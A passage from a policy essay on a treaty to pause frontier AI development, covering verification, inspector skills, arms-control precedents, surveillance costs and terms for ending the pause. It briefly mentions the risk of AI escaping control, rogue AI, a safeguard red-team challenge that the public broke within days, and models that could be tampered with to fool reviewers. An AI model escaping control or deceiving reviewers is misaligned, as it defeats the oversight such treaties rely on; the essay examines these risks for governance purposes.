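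As the comparison with Plan S showed, a hidden project matters less alongside large legal ones. In the Plan A scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Those 500,000 could reach the MIRI ceiling in a little over an hour, so a search good enough for Plan A might not be good enough for the MIRI draft.

Plan A's other main tool is what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. Companies would do their research in special data centres that log nearly everything, including code, experiments and the models' written reasoning. Anyone in the world could ask to see the logs or buy time on the machines to run their own experiments. The model weights would stay inside the data centres, and even the researchers could not see them.

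A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes how far current practice is from full transparency. Its author works at METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, and had recently helped produce a report on risks at the leading companies. For that report, METR could ask only questions with an obvious link to the risk of AI escaping control, which ruled out requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Companies could redact their answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. The author argues that full transparency would make checking a rule almost trivial, because outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, could see for themselves what a company was doing.

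Such openness is the most thorough form of stewardship proposed, because it would keep the whole field up to date, not just two governments' teams. It would also help covert projects learn new methods. The AI Futures Project's rough guess is that about two-thirds of new methods would leak to them under full transparency, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a secure perimeter and auditors released only redacted reports, and 14% if researchers could neither leave nor communicate with the outside. It still prefers full transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. The METR evaluator likes the idea but expects governments to settle for a weaker system built on outside auditors, because full openness would expose companies' most valuable secrets and eliminate much of America's lead.

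### Transparency against security

That reluctance fits a theory from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Their paper *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that it helps a rival attack or outcompete it. If no arrangement does both, the countries keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

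One of their cases is Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that inspectors who could go anywhere would expose him to his enemies. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN inspection body to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. But when he obstructed the inspectors, it looked like proof that he was hiding weapons.

Under stewardship, inspectors would have to look closely at a small number of sites, where they would see valuable secrets, including working code, training methods and the team's skills. A decay treaty leaves fewer secrets of that kind, but a forbidden project could be anywhere, so inspectors would need access to military bases, intelligence agencies and ordinary companies. The MIRI draft would make inspections of sensitive sites less intrusive because governments would otherwise refuse them, but those are also the sites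 where a government would be most likely to put a secret project.

Technology might ease the conflict. Baker and colleagues describe devices, vetted by both sides, that would record the data passing between chips or the power they draw, then check it against the declared use without showing it to foreign officials. Their proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they expect that cheaters could get around the hardware-based checks until much more research and testing is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that physical access, such as visits to data centres, can often replace tools that don't exist yet. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on visits, which reveal more than any other kind of monitoring. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that investing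 in verification research before a treaty could reduce both its cost and the security worries.

### Keeping the inspectors skilled

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has already had to deal with the disappearance of the weapons its inspectors were trained to inspect. Much of their early work was watching countries destroy declared stockpiles, the last of which was eliminated in July 2023. Most staff can serve no more than seven years, so people with first-hand experience of the weapons leave steadily. An advisory panel chaired by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus examined the problem in 2011, and member states agreed that year to let the organisation rehire former inspectors. Two years later Syria joined the convention, and the OPCW suddenly had to verify the removal of some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil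 war.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deliberately preserves some relevant skills. It lets each member hold up to a tonne of the most dangerous agents for research, medicine and protection, and make small amounts in declared facilities that inspectors visit. The laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW must pass regular tests in which they identify chemicals that the organisers have added to samples. A laboratory that does badly can lose its designation.

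An AI inspectorate could test itself similarly. Organisers would hide a training run among a data centre's normal work and see whether the inspectors found it. But they would need somebody who knew how to hide one well, and such people would become hard to find without frontier training. The German nuclear regulators mentioned earlier had a similar recruitment problem.

Proposals for AI verification focus more on tools than on the people who would use them. None of Scher's 28 mechanisms is a programme for training inspectors, though several would need expert staff, including resident auditors, code reviewers and people to judge whether a training method is new. Baker and colleagues want teams to attack proposed devices to find their weaknesses, and the best people for that job are probably engineers from the companies the treaty would restrict. Such experts are in short supply today. METR's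 first exercise with a tester working inside a company, for example, relied on one employee for three weeks. AI systems could take over some of the reviewing, but each side would then have to trust a model that the other might have trained or tampered with.

### How each design looks from the other side

Countries that give up a capability may resent those that still maintain it. During the test-ban negotiations in 1996, India's ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, objected that the draft banned only explosions, so countries with nuclear weapons could keep improving them in the laboratory, using computers and data from past tests, while others could not do the same. India also wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament. It blocked agreement in Geneva, voted against the treaty at the United Nations in September and tested its own weapons in May 1998.

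India's objection was accurate, though it was partly self-serving because India was protecting its own option to build a bomb. The stewardship programme that reassured American generals gave India a reason to refuse.

Europe or India could distrust an AI stewardship treaty between Washington and Beijing, because those two countries would keep teams ready to build the most powerful systems while everyone else promised not to try. Washington and Beijing might also see each other's readiness drills as preparation to break the pause. Opening drills to inspectors and letting other countries send engineers to train with the teams would help, but would also give more people the skills the pause is meant to contain.

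Letting skills decay signals commitment to a pause more clearly than preserving them does. A government that breaks up its best team would need time to rebuild it, which would set back any plan to cheat. The signal works only if rivals believe there is no second team, so it is more convincing from an open country than from a closed one, although the closed country may have a greater need to reassure its rivals.

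The leading country would also lose more under a treaty that erodes skills. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts America's lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and questions whether China would feel threatened enough to accept such an intrusive deal, given its strength in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. Replying under the post, a member of the AI Futures Project said that the side falling behind has more reason to want an agreement, and that the United States would become keener if China caught up. If that is right, a treaty that erodes skills would be hardest to sell to whichever country is ahead when talks begin.

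Working experts can build trust in ways that officials can't. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit and did not ratify it. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. The American method measured an explosion's size from the speed at which its shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. The two countries agreed on new verification rules and ratified the treaty in 1990.

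Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, visited Russia's weapons laboratories in February 1992. Over the next two decades, scientists from both countries ran joint experiments and improved the protection of Russian nuclear material against theft. Hecker later edited a history of the work, *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016). The Russians let Americans into places that had not appeared on public maps a few years earlier. It helped that the visitors were weapons scientists, who understood what they saw and had secrets of their own to protect.

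This counts in favour of stewardship, because a treaty that scattered its experts would have fewer people able to do the same. But the cooperation followed a political thaw, and Russian laboratories badly needed the money. It shrank as relations worsened, and Russia ended most of the nuclear security work after the 2014 conflict over Ukraine. The American and Chinese weapons laboratories started their own exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Kokotajlo still hopes for something like the contact between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War, with hundreds of people on each side in constant touch. He acknowledges that the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project then.

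### Tracking researchers and everyone else

Interviews and job monitoring would apply to people who had done nothing wrong. Scher's list of checks also includes monitoring software on work computers and secure offices where staff may not bring their phones. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The home government's right to sit in on interviews might protect a researcher from a foreign interrogator, but anyone reporting a violation would have to do so in front of the government committing it.

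Even democracies have monitored scientists badly. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to find economic spies. Several cases against academics of Chinese descent failed, including one against the MIT engineer Gang Chen, and the department ended the programme in 2022. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), and 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers. Many of the people an AI treaty would monitor also have ties to both the US and China.

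Plan A would track fewer individuals but could expose far more people's AI use to governments. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan's monitoring devices would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost anything that passes through an AI system, at a time when most work would depend on AI. Some computing would come with a promise that nobody stores the user's requests, but at the plan's proposed limits, only about one-millionth of the total would have a full guarantee.

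The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. It thinks surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that only Plan S, the near-total shutdown, could plausibly be less threatening in this respect. A shutdown would remove the need to monitor new training, but governments would still have to watch existing models that were good enough to help with banned research.

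As AI models become able to do more of the research, knowing where the researchers are helps less. Scher points out that a covert project needs both experts and chips until models can do the experts' work, and then needs only chips. Scher also thinks monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But a model does what its users ask, so inspectors looking for forbidden research would have to screen users' requests, including those from people who have never trained a model.

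## How to combine the two designs and plan for the end of the pause

A treaty could let people forget how to build stronger models while paying others to stay good at testing existing ones and detecting violations. This mixed design also needs a plan for the treaty's last years, because a careless restart could undo the safety gained during the pause.

### Which skills to keep

Drafters can sort most skills by asking whether they would help a cheater and whether anyone else would need them during the pause. Research on better training methods would help a cheater a great deal, and nobody else needs it while the limits hold, so a treaty can let it lapse. Inspectors and evaluators, who test what a model can do and whether it behaves dangerously, are needed throughout and would help a cheater less. The skill of running very large training jobs is harder to sort, because it would help a cheater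 but honest parties would also need it once the pause ended.

The MIRI draft already sorts work in roughly this way. Its technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, and Scher and colleagues would have it test legally trained models to see whether the limits still made sense. The body would need evaluators for as long as the agreement lasted. The draft also sets a limit of 10^23 operations for further training of models that existed before the agreement. A thousand H100s could do that in a little over two days, so safety researchers could keep modifying strong models and would retain some training skill by doing so.

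According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), deciding when to allow stronger models takes very detailed technical analysis, which a single closed-off regulator would struggle to do. The post favors having many outside auditors, with companies attacking each other's systems to find flaws, and suggests that better decisions might be worth giving up several years of slowdown. A treaty that preserved the skills of only a handful of official evaluators would therefore be a poor substitute for this wider group.

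Some of the skills a treaty preserves will also help with the work it restricts. For example, if an evaluator writes a good test of whether a model can do AI research, a developer could train a model to pass it.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of the value of safety staff. It assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. Over five years that compounds to less than 1%, which is hard to believe because researchers would have to learn as much from the same frozen models in the fifth year as in the first. The model also assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power. If that is roughly right, a treaty could secure much of the benefit by paying researchers' salaries.

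### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* is the closest legal model for a mixed design. Governments that gave up chemical weapons still wanted to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes against real agents, so the annex allows each member up to a tonne of agents such as sarin. Such testing counts as a protective purpose, which the Convention defines as one directly related to defence against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons.

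The one-tonne limit covers both what a country holds at any time and what it acquires in a year. The country must normally make these agents at a single small facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500, and the production line may not run continuously. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, and laboratories that make less than 100 grams for medicine or research need not declare their production. Governments send inspectors a detailed description of a new facility 180 days before it opens. Every year they report what the facility made and what they expect it to make next.

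The limits on vessels matter as much as the limit on quantity. Staff who know how to make nerve agent still can't make a military stockpile quickly with that equipment. An AI treaty could copy this by allowing each party one declared laboratory with, say, 1,000 H100s. The laboratory could complete a training run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about three weeks, but a run fifty times larger would take more than three years.

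The convention's record is good on large arsenals. Scher and colleagues note that members declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them, and the declared stockpiles are gone. It has done worse against governments willing to lie. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. In 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement and had announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its stockpile. Nobody has shown publicly that the agent in either case came from a declared protective facility. The permission for protective work does not seem to have enabled these attacks, but its limits could not stop anyone from making weapons elsewhere.

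Novichoks were also missing from the convention's list of chemicals to declare and inspect until members agreed to add them in 2019. The MIRI draft avoids this gap for monitored training runs because it lists approved methods and forbids new ones by default.

The one-tonne allowance has no good equivalent for finished models. Testing a chemical uses it up, whereas a forbidden model can be run any number of times, and anyone who steals its weights can copy it. An AI treaty would do better to let researchers practise, limit their equipment and forbid them to keep the models they train.

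### One laboratory for everyone

The parties could share one laboratory instead of each running their own. Its staff would keep or lose their skills together, which would remove much of the danger that one side stays in practice while another does not. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a single project to build human-level AI might govern itself. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever computing power passed a set threshold, and whenever they found a worrying ability in a model. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency halt. The same rules would suit a laboratory that only tested models.

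Sharing can also spread skills. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them. A shared AI laboratory that trained engineers from thirty countries would give each of their governments someone who could start a secret project.

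Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also sees a political obstacle, because a global development project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any one member. If the treaty could not end until a particular country joined the project, that country could prolong the pause by staying out. A shared laboratory for evaluation and safety would threaten members less than one that built stronger models, so it could open at the start of a pause and add large-scale training only near the end.

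### Five years or several decades

How long drafters expect the pause to last affects nearly every other choice. After a five-year pause, almost everyone who had trained frontier models could probably regain their skills fairly soon. Letting those skills lapse would therefore add little delay, and a clumsy restart could do a lot of harm, so there is a strong case for keeping a few teams in practice.

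Skills will erode during a longer pause, whatever the treaty's terms. An engineer who led training runs at 40 would be 65 after a 25-year pause. Keeping frontier teams ready for that long would mean training a new generation in the skills the treaty restricts. It makes more sense to let those skills lapse and decide in advance who will relearn them and when.

Drafters will not know for certain how long the pause will last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's advice on choosing between its two plans. Plan S, the near-total shutdown, suits people who expect the deal to be stable and think that stronger models early on would add little safety or too much risk. Plan A suits people who expect the deal to break down and think early scaling is safe and useful. Similarly, a party that doubts the pause will last ten years has good reason to keep its people in practice.

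Plan A's five-year pause may be optimistic. In Gan's model, cooperation would last only about half that long even if monitoring cost half as much as assumed.

### Agreeing on when to stop

Finke examined eight international agreements, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found that none defined conditions for ending the agreement once it had succeeded. Most only explained how a dissatisfied member could leave. Drafters of an AI pause treaty would therefore have to invent much of their plan for ending the pause.

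The paper describes a hypothetical agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap training compute, with some weaker AI powers outside it. Signatories cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke expects the cap to rise in steps and calls whatever must happen before each rise a relaxation condition. A termination condition ends the agreement altogether.

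A good condition for ending the pause would track the real level of risk, leave governments some freedom, be easy to verify and have worked before, and Finke ranks these aims in that order. No candidate does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. A period without AI accidents might result from the limits themselves, and anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident. Evidence of real progress in safety research and in society's readiness would track risk best, but it is harder to judge. For example, Finke describes a test of a system's safeguards in which testers spent 3,000 hours without anyone defeating all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

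Finke proposes postponing the hardest decision, which is what conditions must be met before restrictions are relaxed. The restrictions would begin at once and last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. Any member could leave because of extraordinary events on four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest builders have taken to finish a frontier data centre.

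The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions once alignment research has a record of solving problems over several years, experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work, governments can control misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious, internationally monitored project is in place to build it. Governments might also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power first. A member leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment.

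A deadlock would probably end the pause under Finke's terms but would prolong it under MIRI's. Finke's terms therefore give companies a date to prepare for, and Finke warns that developers could use the last years of a fixed term to do so. Under MIRI's terms, either Washington or Beijing could block a restart indefinitely. An open-ended pause also gives nobody a reason to pay for teams that might never be needed.

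Neither proposal links the notice period to skills. If one party leaves on four months' notice and the others need a year to retrain their staff, the notice is too short, even if they can build data centres quickly. Drafters could set the notice period to the time the slowest member needs to restart, as measured in drills.

### Restarting after years away

The history of nuclear testing suggests that a break makes people worse at noticing when their predictions are wrong. In AI, this would matter most when large training runs restart. A team that had never seen a large run go wrong would be supervising a large run, possibly with far more chips than any earlier team had used, and with rivals restarting at the same time. It would probably lean on AI agents trained before the pause, whose mistakes it might also miss.

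A staged restart would limit the damage. The parties could raise the ceiling on training runs tenfold at a time, starting with sizes that developers had managed safely before the pause. At each new size, each side would train one model with the other side's engineers present, and both would share a log of every fault. Evaluators would test both models before the parties raised the ceiling again. The MIRI draft already requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10^22 operations, and that rule could stay in force throughout the restart.

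*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* suggests putting the long stops near the beginning. In its 18-month scenario, a stop reduces total risk only if it begins before about month 13. After that, the danger of keeping a stronger model in use while waiting outweighs the time saved later. The calculation leaves out what researchers learn while waiting, so a late stop could still be worthwhile if they had found a specific problem to solve.

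If a restart produced a catastrophically dangerous model, lowering the ceiling again would not remove it. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them, even on small clusters. The restart therefore needs a test that can stop it before anyone builds such a model, which is a reason to keep evaluators in practice for the whole pause.

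After a pause of several decades, whoever relearned first would have a lead. The safest order is probably to retrain safety and evaluation staff first, in a joint laboratory with surviving veterans as teachers, and then national teams once all sides have people who have completed a large training run. Each government would have to trust that the others were not retraining a team at home in the meantime.

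### Draft terms for 5 and 25 years

The terms below show how these choices might look in a treaty between two leading AI powers. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them as a package. Replica runs are the inspected repeats of old training runs described earlier.

| Term | 5-year pause | 25-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training runs | Up to 10^24 operations | Up to 10^24 at first, cut threefold whenever tests show a threefold gain in efficiency |
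| Frontier-sized practice | One replica run per party each year, up to 5 × 10^25 operations | None until year 20, then only in a joint laboratory |
| Staff for large training runs | 75 per party | None until year 20, then 150 in the joint laboratory |
| Safety, evaluation and inspection staff | 1,000 per party | 500 per party, including 50 newcomers a year |
| New AI chips | Replacements only | Replacements only |
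| Reports on chips, runs and staff | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
| Scheduled reviews | Month 48 | Every three years, and year 20 |
| Immediate review | An undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100s, or a permitted model as capable as the best from before the pause | The same |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 24 months |
| Restart | Ceiling rises tenfold at a time, at least 6 months apart | Ceiling rises tenfold at a time, at least 12 months apart |

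**Run sizes.** The ceiling comes from the MIRI draft. If efficiency triples each year, as it usually does, today's 10^26-operation models would fit under the ceiling after a little over four years. A five-year treaty therefore needs its research limits to slow progress only slightly, but a 25-year treaty would have to slow it about sixfold. Even then, efficiency would triple roughly four times in 25 years, and the cuts would lower the ceiling to about 10^22 operations. A replica run of the permitted size would last long enough on 20,000 H100s to encounter faults that appear only after several weeks.

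**Staff.** With 75 people each, the two sides could together form one full team of the size David Luan suggested. Neither would have a full team alone, although either could call back former staff. The 2,000 safety, evaluation and inspection jobs would equal about two-fifths of the technical staff at the leading companies and would cost $1 billion a year at $500,000 each. The longer pause needs fewer people because there would be fewer new models to study. With 50 newcomers a year, people would stay for about ten years, longer than most OPCW staff may serve. Retraining starts in year 20 because a lead engineer who was 40 at the beginning would then be 60 and probably still able to teach.

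The combined design keeps compute flat because compute growth shortens the response window in Gan's model. A cheater that began the day after filing a report would use up about a seventh of the critical 6.89-month window before its next report was due if reports were monthly, and more than two-fifths if they were quarterly. The 25-year version can tolerate quarterly reports only because lapsed skills should lengthen the window, so it might need monthly reports for its first few years, before those skills have lapsed.

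**Reviews and withdrawal.** An undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the ceiling within weeks, so the discovery of one should trigger a review without waiting for the next scheduled meeting. The review at month 48 leaves a year to settle the restart. MIRI's draft has reviews every three years. Six months' notice of withdrawal allows Finke's four months plus two more for getting a practised crew onto a new cluster. Two years' notice matches the Washington Naval Treaty and gives unpractised parties time to retrain.

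### Signs that the mixture is failing

A mixed treaty can fail by preserving too much skill or too little, and the symptoms differ.

| Sign | What it may mean | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safety projects keep producing more capable models | Teams are doing capability research under a safety label | Ban the method and cut the team's computing allowance |
| Inspectors miss training runs that organisers hid as a test | Inspection skills are fading | Rehire former inspectors and let current ones join replica runs |
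| One party's restart drills take twice as long as the other's | Skills are fading unevenly | Suspend the faster side's replica runs, or train the crews together |
| A permitted model matches the best from before the pause | Methods are still improving | Lower the ceiling and look for the source of the improvement |
| Several training specialists leave in the same month | A covert project may be recruiting | Interview colleagues and ask for an inspection |
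| Companies hire training staff as the end date approaches | They expect the limits to lapse | Hold the review early and extend the chip limit past the end date |

Most of these signs can have innocent causes. Specialists may leave because a company offers them more money, and a broken cooling system may slow a drill. The MIRI draft would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge another government's concern and five days to explain. That seems long enough to explain a missing engineer but too short to resolve a dispute about whether a training method is dangerous.

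The draft would also let the head of its technical body tighten run limits immediately in an emergency. Those changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved them, so the United States or China could end a response to its own conduct by withholding approval. Drafters could instead keep an emergency limit in force until both governments agreed to lift it. Either government could then hold the other to a stricter limit in bad faith, but that would slow both programmes.
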